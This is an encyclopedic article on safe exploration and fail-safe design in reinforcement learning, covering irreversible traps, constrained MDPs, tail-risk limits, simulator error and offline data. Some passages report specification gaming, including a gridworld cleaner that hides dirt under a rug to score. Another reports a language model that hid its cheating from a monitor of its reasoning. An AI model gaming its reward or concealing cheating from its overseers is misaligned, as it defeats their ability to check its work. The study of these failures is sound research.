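# Safe exploration and fail-safe design in reinforcement learning

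## Why exploration can cause lasting harm

Safe exploration is the study of how a machine that learns by trial and error can gather experience without doing irreparable damage. Fail-safe design is the much older engineering practice of building systems that come to rest in a harmless state when a part breaks. The two fields overlap when a learning system acts on something real, such as a robot arm, a chemical plant or a live computer network, because the effects of a bad trial outlast the experiment.

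### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make decisions in sequence. An agent, usually a program and sometimes a program with a body, acts on an environment step by step. At each step it receives the state (the situation as it now stands) and chooses an action. The environment then passes to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward, and the usual target, as Murphy defines it in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the expected sum of rewards:

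V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over every run that policy π could produce, weighted by each run's probability.

The standard mathematical model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of reaching each possible next state from each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent starts without the table and has to estimate it from the transitions it observes.

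Experience often comes in episodes, each a run from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment returns to a start, as with a new game or a fresh simulation. Other tasks continue without resetting. For those, designers commonly discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kearns and Singh (2002) show in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that rewards beyond a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, times a logarithmic factor, hardly change the total. With γ at 0.99, even a very bad event a thousand steps away counts for almost nothing.

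### Two ways of exploring, neither with a notion of danger

An agent that always repeats the best action it has found so far may never find a better one. Agents therefore have to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

Epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration method, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one of the ten actions available in some state is ruinous. Each visit to that state then carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin from the random draw alone, and over a hundred visits the chance grows to about 63 per cent. Only a smaller ε reduces this risk, because the random draw ignores the value estimates, however accurate they are.

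Optimistic exploration is more systematic. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced an algorithm in which the agent keeps a complete model of its environment, most of it fictitious at first. In this model, every action the agent has not yet tried enough in a given state leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum possible reward forever. The agent computes the best policy for the model, follows it for a while, and records where each action led. Once it has enough records for an action in a given state, it replaces the fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies and computes a new policy. The proof that the algorithm works relies on the fact that, at any time, the agent's policy is either close to optimal or likely to lead it soon to something it has not yet learned.

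The model assigns every untried action the highest possible value, whether it leads to treasure or off a cliff, so the agent tries both unless it is already earning close to the maximum. A single fall does not correct that value, because the proof requires many trials of each action. The required number grows with the cube of the number of states, the planning horizon and the desired precision. For four states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, it is about four billion trials of each action. No practitioner would use this worst-case figure, but it shows how far the theory relies on the agent being able to recover from mistakes and try again.

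Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither recipe includes any attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They suspected that more sophisticated methods might be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan over many steps can get into more trouble than one that acts at random. They also thought that a little background knowledge should help a lot. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

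### One trap, and what it does to the guarantees

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort or expense. A simple example shows why such actions matter so much to the theory. A wheeled cleaning robot can be in one of four states: Dock, Hall, Landing or Stairwell. It can move in both directions between Dock and Hall, and between Hall and Landing. It can also move from Landing to Stairwell, but then it falls down the stairs and cannot leave. The robot can earn reward in the first three states but not in the fourth, so this one move ends its chance of earning any more.

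Without the Stairwell, the environment in the drawing is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives this definition and describes it informally as the condition that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Some authors call such an environment "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy, not just some suitable one, reaches every state. With the Stairwell included, the environment is not ergodic, because no policy leads from the Stairwell back to the Hall.

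Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to this. They define the diameter D of an environment as the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for that pair. Without the Stairwell the diameter of the drawing is 2, the number of moves from Dock to Landing. Their algorithm then carries a bound on regret, the reward that an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward that the learner did collect. After T steps, with S states and A actions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

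c · D · S · √( T · A · log(T/δ) )

for some constant c. The reason for the factor D is intuitive. An exploratory step may take the learner into a bad part of the environment, and getting back costs about D steps of lost reward. With the Stairwell included, D is infinite, and the bound then says only that the loss is less than infinity.

Other guarantees still hold when there is a trap, but meeting them doesn't show that the agent avoided it. Brafman and Tennenholtz score a policy by its value from the worst starting state. In the drawing that state is the Stairwell, so every policy scores zero, and a robot at the bottom of the stairs has matched the benchmark. Kearns and Singh observe that with discounting a learner cannot make up for its "youthful mistakes", so they guarantee a near-optimal policy only from the state in which learning stops. If it stops in the Stairwell, the theorem holds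 because all policies are equally good there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) find in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory treats errors as recoverable, by resetting the agent periodically, requiring that every state be reachable, or judging the agent only on how well it does after its errors.

Brafman and Tennenholtz openly discuss this difficulty. If all but one of the actions in a state lead somewhere terrible, a learner without prior knowledge can find the exception only by trying actions and coming back after each mistake. Plaut and colleagues reduce the problem to two untried actions that the agent cannot tell apart from anything it has observed, although one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Safe exploration therefore needs a substitute for the assumption that the agent can always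 get back to the states it has left. The need is pressing for physical machines, because Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most of them would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. They contrast this with a novice pilot of a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

### When the trap is known and the agent takes it anyway

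Even when an agent knows where the trap lies, the policy with the highest average score may still risk falling into it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the detour 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

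The optimal route depends on how heavily future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the direct route is worth about 817 points in total and the detour 800, so a correctly computed optimal policy goes through the crowd. With a factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth about 4,480 points and the detour 8,000, so the optimal policy takes the detour. The choice to go through the crowd is due more to the short horizon than to averaging over outcomes, since even without discounting, the expected total favours the detour from the 23rd trip onward.

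In another of their examples, a player stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player, with one head for each tail, keeps only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the stake every two rounds. In a simulation of ten such players, all ended near zero, and a policy trained with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also lost money. Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a second sense here, calling a reward process ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average along one long run. The distinction matters to anyone with a single robot or a single plant, because good runs by hypothetical copies don't make up for losing the real one.

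### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers faced the problem of lasting harm long before machine learning existed, and they mostly approached it by considering what happens after a failure. A system is fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm. In one kind of railway semaphore signal, for example, a cable holds the arm up at an angle to show that the line is clear, and a horizontal arm means stop. If the cable snaps, gravity pulls the arm down to horizontal and the next train stops, so the failure causes a delay rather than a fatal accident.

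An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so some of its systems have to be fail-operational, which means that they keep working after a failure. A common arrangement has three identical units, such as inertial navigation systems, and a circuit that compares their outputs. When one unit disagrees with the other two, the aircraft keeps using the two that agree. If those two later disagree, the circuit cannot determine which one has failed, and the system switches itself off. Learning machines also differ in whether they can stop safely: a wheeled robot can usually cut its motors, but a quadcopter that does so falls.

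Safe exploration limits what the agent tries, and fail-safe design limits the damage when those limits fail. Fail-safe design also depends on safe exploration. A brake can't help the cleaning robot once it is in the Stairwell, so it has to act on the Landing, and the limits on exploration must keep the robot where the brake still works. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that overrides the learned policy near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. They judged that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but doubted that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

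"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) introduced many people in AI safety to safe exploration, which it described as the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions do not lead to negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and sorted existing work into six approaches. Risk-sensitive criteria replace expected total reward with an objective that penalises rare disasters. Expert demonstrations reduce the need to explore, and simulated exploration lets the agent try dangerous actions in software. Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable. Trusted policy oversight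 limits the agent to actions that a trusted policy could recover from. Human oversight has a person check risky actions, which works only if those actions are few and slow enough.

A team that has to let an agent learn on real equipment first defines, in measurable terms, what must not happen. It then decides what the agent must know beforehand, since thorough exploration is provably fatal in some environments. Training can then proceed under a limit on harm, or expand outward from a set of states the team already trusts, with each action checked before the agent takes it. Next, the team provides ways to undo actions and people who can step in, and then a safe state and a handover to it. Agents built on language models also need their own containment, as the sandbox failures of 2026 showed. Finally, the team tests the whole design and decides whether the evidence is good enough to switch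 it on.

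## Stating what must not happen

A team must turn an instruction such as "stay off the stairs" into numbers before a learning algorithm can use it. The team must decide what the harm is, which states or actions lead to it, which signal detects it, and how often to tolerate it.

### From a hazard to a number

For the cleaning robot, the harm is a fall that wrecks the machine or hits a person below. Only the move from Landing to Stairwell leads to it. An accelerometer would detect the fall too late. A sensor pointed down at the floor ahead is better because it responds while the robot can still brake. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) similarly uses two thresholds so that a robot incurs a cost before it collides.

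The tolerated frequency is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because a small risk per run adds up over training. A limit of one fall per thousand runs allows two falls on average over 2,000 runs, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. A team that has only one robot and wants to keep that chance to 1 per cent must limit the risk of a fall to about five in a million per run.

The right form for a limit often depends on the hazard. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, list torque in a robot arm and pressure in a chemical plant as quantities to limit at every step, since exceeding the limit even once can do permanent damage. For a spacecraft landing or a walking robot that might fall, they describe a limit on the probability of failure. For cases where nobody can write down the cost, *Safe Reinforcement Learning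 with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes inferring both the cost and its threshold from people's preferences.

### Five forms of limit

A cost is a number, kept apart from reward, that records harm or a broken limit at each step. Let R be the total reward of a run and C its total cost. The simplest way to discourage harm is to put a penalty inside the reward:

maximise E[ R − λC ]

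Here λ is the price of one unit of harm, measured in reward. The main alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds a cost function and a cost budget d to an ordinary MDP:

maximise E[ R ] subject to E[ C ] ≤ d

A cost limit and a penalty can lead to different policies even in a tiny problem. Suppose a fast route has reward 10 and cost 2, a slow route has reward 4 and cost 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 1. The best policy within this limit tosses a fair coin before each run to choose the route, which gives an average reward of 7 at an expected cost of exactly 1. An agent penalised by λ per unit of cost always takes the fast route when λ is below 3, incurring twice the allowed cost, and always takes the slow route when λ is above 3. When λ is exactly 3, both routes score the same, so no value of λ makes the coin toss the uniquely best policy.

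*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a similar example with a continuous variable and raises two practical objections to penalties. First, a penalty sets how harm is traded off against the objective, but the resulting level of harm is known only after training. In a task that required removing half of a neural network's parameters, the search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs. Second, penalties weaken accountability, because lowering the coefficient λ relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, while raising the limit d is a visible change. *Position* does not object to penalties for mere preferences.

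A CMDP gives no credit for staying below the budget d, so a harmless policy ranks below one that uses the whole budget for slightly more reward. If less harm is always better, the team can combine the budget with a small penalty for harm. The section on training covers algorithms for solving CMDPs.

A third form limits the probability of any violation during a run:

P( the run enters an unsafe state at any step ) ≤ δ

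This is hard to optimise directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) describes a common substitute, the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of entering an unsafe state, so keeping it at or below δ is sufficient. This limit can be far too strict, because a run that stays unsafe for 50 steps counts 50 times. For a trap with no exit, such as the Stairwell, assigning a cost of 1 only on entry makes the expected total cost equal the probability of a fall. A related limit, value at risk, bounds the probability that total cost exceeds a chosen amount. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) develops a training method for it.

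The strictest form applies at every step, with probability 1:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ for every step t

A hard cap on a run's total cost also fits this form if the agent tracks how much remains. With a cap of 25 and 20 already spent, the next step may cost at most 5. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits at every step are typically designed to satisfy them during training, while those for limits on total cost usually guarantee safety only after learning has converged. This difference matters a lot for safe exploration. The stricter limits usually reduce reward.

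The last form looks at the worst cases. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of runs does not exceed. Some papers use α for the fraction of runs left out of the average, so copying "α = 0.1" without checking the definition may mean averaging the worst 90 per cent.

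### Two policies with the same average

Policy A has a cost of 1 in every run. Policy B has a cost of 100 in one run in a hundred and no cost in the others. The table assumes that each cost falls on a single step.

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty subtracted from expected reward | λ | λ |
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any cost in a run | 100% | 1% |
| Largest cost at any step | 1 | 100 |
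| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |

Both policies satisfy a budget of 1. Only B satisfies a 5 per cent limit on the probability of any violation, and only A satisfies a CVaR limit of 5 on the worst tenth. The right choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If a cost of 1 is a scuffed wall and 100 is a broken hip, A is clearly better. If any contact ruins a sterile batch and the extra damage hardly matters, B is better.

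This problem also appears in experiments. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluated policies from five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. The worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the failure was visible without looking at the tail. The one clear case of a reassuring average was constrained policy optimisation, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of runs.

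Testing a tail limit also requires enough runs to include the rare costly ones. A hundred test runs of policy B would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no costly run, in which case every estimate in its column would be zero.

### Late harm and the discount factor

Many CMDP formulations discount costs in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that costs 100 at step 500 counts as

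100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

A policy that collides at step 500 in every run would therefore meet a discounted budget of 1. Discounting distorts a limit on the probability of failure in the same way. If entering the Stairwell counts as 1 and the robot is certain to enter it at step 500, the discounted total is 0.0066, which looks like a failure probability of less than 1 per cent.

The remedy is to limit the undiscounted total. The robot navigation paper does this and uses discounting only in the estimate that guides learning. Tetteh and Fleming likewise train with discounted estimates and evaluate with undiscounted totals. Reported safety figures may be discounted or undiscounted, so it helps to check which. In a task that never ends, an undiscounted total can grow without bound, so the limit has to be a rate, such as violations per operating hour.

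### Absolute prohibitions and weighed costs

Should any amount of reward be able to buy a harmful act? A penalty says yes, at price λ. An absolute prohibition says no.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for prohibition. If an AI system concludes that killing millions of people is the best option, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that it has found a good reason. A ban therefore improves the system's expected behaviour, even though the ban ignores consequences. Barrington applies the same argument to exploration, because acts that harmful are so unlikely to be optimal that an agent loses almost nothing by never trying them.

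Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, uses such prohibitions for a short list of acts, including serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties. In its published guidance, Anthropic tells Claude to treat them as limits on which actions are acceptable and not to weigh them against anything else. Claude should become more suspicious if it meets a persuasive argument for crossing one. Anthropic accepts that this approach will sometimes give the wrong answer. For instance, Claude may not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack.

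The best argument for weighing risks instead of following fixed rules is that almost every action carries some risk. A rule against any risk of killing would forbid driving to the shops, while a rule against only actions certain to kill would allow a 90 per cent risk of death. Fixed rules can also go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee. Anthropic says this too, and leaves most of Claude's decisions to judgement.

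Barrington deals with risk by rounding. The agent calculates the expected violation of its duties, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and uses ordinary value only to break ties. A small risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, while the same risk of killing a billion does not. Barrington accepts an odd consequence of this rule. In one example, a revolver with one loaded chamber in a hundred is pointed at one person. Firing would kill that person but save many others if the loaded chamber is in position, and would only frighten the person if it is not. An agent that knew which chamber was in position would never fire, because firing would be either a certain killing or a pointless scare. If it didn't know, it should fire, because the 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero and the chance of saving many others breaks the tie.

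Rounding can also lead an agent to split one forbidden risk into a hundred permitted ones. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent accumulates risk, which makes the prohibition much like a cost budget. Both sides need a tolerance for risk, but they disagree about whether more reward can justify a larger one.

A flat prohibition works best when the agent can always decline. Anthropic points out that refusing never violates any of the hard constraints it sets for Claude. A quadcopter in the air cannot decline to act, so its designers have to state what probability of harm they will accept.

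### Worse off than under another action

The limits described so far measure how bad an outcome was, not whether a different action would have led to a better one. A patient may die despite the best available treatment, while another recovers only partly from an operation when tablets would have cured her completely. A limit on deaths would count only the first patient.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparison. For a patient in state x, let Y(a) be the outcome under action a and Y(a′) the outcome under a reference action, with higher numbers better. The harm rate is the share of such patients who do worse under a:

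HR(x; a, a′) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

A related measure, the harm value, averages how much patients lose, counting those who are no worse off as zero. In an invented example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first step gives a total of 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4.

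Nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between them. No amount of ordinary treatment data can determine ρ. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under either treatment, and surgery is better by 1 on average. For the same data, their formula then gives a harm rate of 24 per cent if ρ is 0, 16 per cent if it is 0.5, and about 1 per cent if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

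They also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Subtracting a penalty for harm cut the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on the settings, but also lowered the average outcome from 6.06 to between 4.90 and 5.70. The reported harm rate of the unpenalised policy is 0.268 for every assumed ρ, which is surprising given the formula, so the results are weak evidence about how much that assumption matters. The choice of reference action also matters, as it does for side-effect penalties.

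### When the agent meets the measure and the harm continues

An agent can score well on a badly chosen cost signal while still causing harm, so the team can't detect the problem from those scores alone. It needs a second measure of harm that isn't used in training.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaner on a grid of 25 cells. The cleaner can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's score reached 23 without delivering any dirt to the bin. Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for ending a run while still holding dirt. The new agent also scored 23, but it delivered two of the four pieces. The sensor's score did not distinguish the two agents, and a cost based on visible dirt would have had the same defect.

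Osei's cost function worked because the environment's designer knew both ways an agent could cheat. It also relied on stored demonstrations of proper cleaning. An earlier version lost these demonstrations during training, and its performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

A cost signal can also miss a harm because the harm is rare. In a counterexample from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), an agent chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one that earns more. The agent learns from a cost model whose training data happened to contain no accidents, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. Real accidents keep raising the penalty weight, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. A penalty weight that keeps rising without changing the agent's behaviour is a warning sign that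 the cost model may be missing a harm.

In a small training run of a language model at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

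## What the agent must know before it explores

A cost budget limits how much harm the agent may do, but it does not identify which actions are harmful. The agent cannot safely find them by trial, because a single fall down the stairs would destroy the cleaning robot. The agent therefore needs some knowledge of danger from another source before it explores, and a theorem shows how badly it can do without that knowledge.

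### What happens to an agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act optimally wherever they find themselves. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between the value of such an agent's policy and the best value achievable from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Like Kearns and Singh's guarantee, this is a modest requirement that even a robot at the bottom of the stairs can meet.

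The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Given this, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause E with at least some fixed probability ε. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to destroy itself.

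The proof first shows that the agent tries every plan again and again. Suppose the agent gives up the plan of driving along the very edge of the top step after n − 1 tries. A second environment could match the real one exactly, except that the nth try brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent has to become optimal in it. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it never makes the nth try in the second one either. It therefore forgoes maximal reward forever, which contradicts its optimality there. So the agent never gives up the plan for good. If each try destroys the robot with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, that is below 0.7 per cent after 500 tries.

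One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem doesn't say when the destruction will happen, and "incapacitated" is open to interpretation. A gate across the stairs makes a fall inaccessible, but the robot can still clean and can still come to harm in other ways. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, one that weighs possible environments by their probability, with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but has an even chance of never paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected discounted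 average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops.

That agent is only as careful as its initial probabilities. If they put enough weight on a paradise at the foot of the stairs, it will drive down to look. The practical question is therefore where a team can get trustworthy knowledge that rules such possibilities out. (Asking a mentor is another way round the theorem, covered in the section on human intervention.)

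### Known dynamics, or a safe policy with room to spare

The most useful things for the agent to know are the safety limit and the dynamics, meaning how its actions change the state. A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a deceleration of a needs v²/2a to stop. At 1 metre per second and 2 metres per second squared, that is 25 centimetres, so the agent may try anything on the Landing that leaves it at least that far from the edge. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that an agent with full knowledge of the safety constraint doesn't need to learn what is dangerous, but that teams often lack this knowledge. The dynamics can also change after a team measures them. A wet floor that halves the braking force doubles the stopping distance to 50 centimetres.

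A team may instead know one safe policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some earlier guarantees of this kind assume that the agent knows a policy that meets the limits with some slack, that someone resets the agent periodically, and that the agent observes the safety costs. Liaw and Plaut add that these methods generally need a bound on how bad a single violation can be.

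How often the agent can try something new depends on the slack between the safe policy's expected cost and the budget, and on the bound on the cost of a single run. Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 1 per run, the safe policy's expected cost is 0.8, and no run can cost more than 20. If the agent tries something new in a fraction p of runs, its expected cost is at most 0.8(1 − p) + 20p, which is within the budget if p is at most about 1 per cent. With no slack or no bound, the permitted fraction is zero. SOOPER, a method described in the section on expanding from a safe set, also starts from a prior policy.

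### Simulators, and pessimism about their errors

An agent can fall down the stairs in a simulator without doing any real damage, but what it learns there transfers only if the simulator resembles the world closely enough, and no simulator matches it exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation. The team trains the policy in many copies of the simulator, with different values for properties such as mass or motor strength, and keeps the average cost across the copies within the budget.

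*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on simulated copies of the environment can produce an agent that exceeds its cost budget, even when every copy is close to reality. In the paper's example, an agent makes one choice and then ends up in either a state that earns reward and incurs cost forever or one that does neither. Suppose that in every copy the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 55 per cent and the cautious action with probability 50 per cent, while the real figures are 60 and 55. If the budget allows at most 55 per cent, training selects the bold action and the real system goes over budget. Averaging over more copies does not help, because the probability of reaching the costly state is too low in all of them.

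As and colleagues derive a bound on how far the simulated cost can mislead:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + ( γL / (1 − γ) ) · E[ D(s, a) ]

D(s, a) is the distance between the simulator's distribution of the next state and the world's. L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so small errors in the simulator can have a large effect.

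Nobody can compute D without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with a measure of disagreement. At each step, the algorithm feeds the same state and action to several randomised simulators and adds up the variances of the predicted next state's components. This sum, v(s, a), goes into the cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

An ordinary CMDP algorithm then trains the policy on c̃. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree, such as a pole balanced almost upright, where a slight push can tip it either way. Eight simulators per step were enough to keep costs within budget in the three tasks where the team varied the number.

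The team tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, after training the policies only in simulation. For the Go1, a step incurred a cost if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real hardware. The Go1 walked about as well under either method, and the car earned more reward with SPiDR because the less cautious policies overshot the target.

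Two simpler remedies did worse. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. On the real car, training with a budget of zero still led to violations, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met such a strict limit. A tighter budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

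SPiDR's guarantee holds if λv is at least as large as the true error term. As and colleagues prove a high-probability bound of this kind on the assumption that the real dynamics lie close to the average of the randomised simulators. Even under that assumption, adding more simulators does not remove all of the error. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they can agree on a wrong prediction. In one simulated test, however, SPiDR was the only one of the four methods to satisfy the limit, even though the training model of the car omitted tyre forces.

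The choice of λ is a weaker point. The recommended procedure starts on the real machine with the largest λ in a plausible range and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is therefore safe only if the initial guess is high enough, and making that guess requires knowing how good the simulator is. Each later reduction is also a small experiment on the real machine.

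### Recorded data and demonstrations

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from stored records, without new trials. The training is therefore harmless, but the resulting policy may be unsafe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) note in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that standard offline methods neither assume that the records exclude unsafe states nor guarantee that the learned policy avoids those states.

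Records that contain only safe runs don't show the agent which actions are dangerous. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after action a in state s. Each update assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate. If no recorded robot ever drove off the Landing, the estimate for doing so is a guess, and if it is too high, the updates also inflate the estimates for actions that lead up to it.

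Lim and colleagues therefore tie the estimates to a behaviour policy, the policy that collects the data, which they assume never leaves the safe set. It need not be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn something. The team can build it from a trusted controller or fit it to recorded safe runs. Training first fits Q to the target

r + γτ · ln Σ b(a|s′) · exp( Q(s′, a)/τ ), summed over actions a

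and then derives the policy

π(a|s) ∝ b(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/τ )

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and b(a|s) is the behaviour policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly zero. The adjustment is used only in the calculation, not to collect data. An action that the behaviour policy rarely takes contributes little to the target, even if its estimated value is high.

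How often the learned policy takes a risky action that the behaviour policy rarely takes depends on τ. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a risky action 1 per cent of the time and a safe one 99 per cent, and training overestimates the value of the risky action by 5 units when the two are equally good. With τ at 5, the learned policy takes the risky action about 3 per cent of the time. With τ at 1, it does so 60 per cent of the time. The method strongly favours safe behaviour but does not rule out risky actions, so a team that needs an absolute prohibition has to add one.

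The experiments were small. In FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes, the hand-made behaviour policy gave zero probability to every action that led into a hole and favoured the best paths, so the designers had already supplied most of the answer. The new method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With a choice of two actions, their method reached the best possible score, while most of the established methods failed or were unstable. With continuous forces and a behaviour policy fitted only to recordings, their method was overly cautious and scored poorly, which Lim and colleagues attributed to errors in the fitted policy. The established methods learned from the same behaviour policies, so the new learning rule did not make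 training safer, though it can improve the final policy.

Demonstrations are records of someone doing the task well, and the simplest way to use them is to copy the demonstrator, but a copy is not automatically safe. Lim and colleagues warn that a policy fitted to safe data can still give some probability to actions that lead outside that data, so they do not let the fitted policy act during training. Small errors can also carry a copy into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to imitate. A demonstrator's failure to mention a danger is also weak evidence that none exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

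### Similar situations and the option to abstain

An agent with neither a simulator nor a record of danger may still know that similar situations have similar results. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Without some assumption about similar states, its experience would therefore hardly help.

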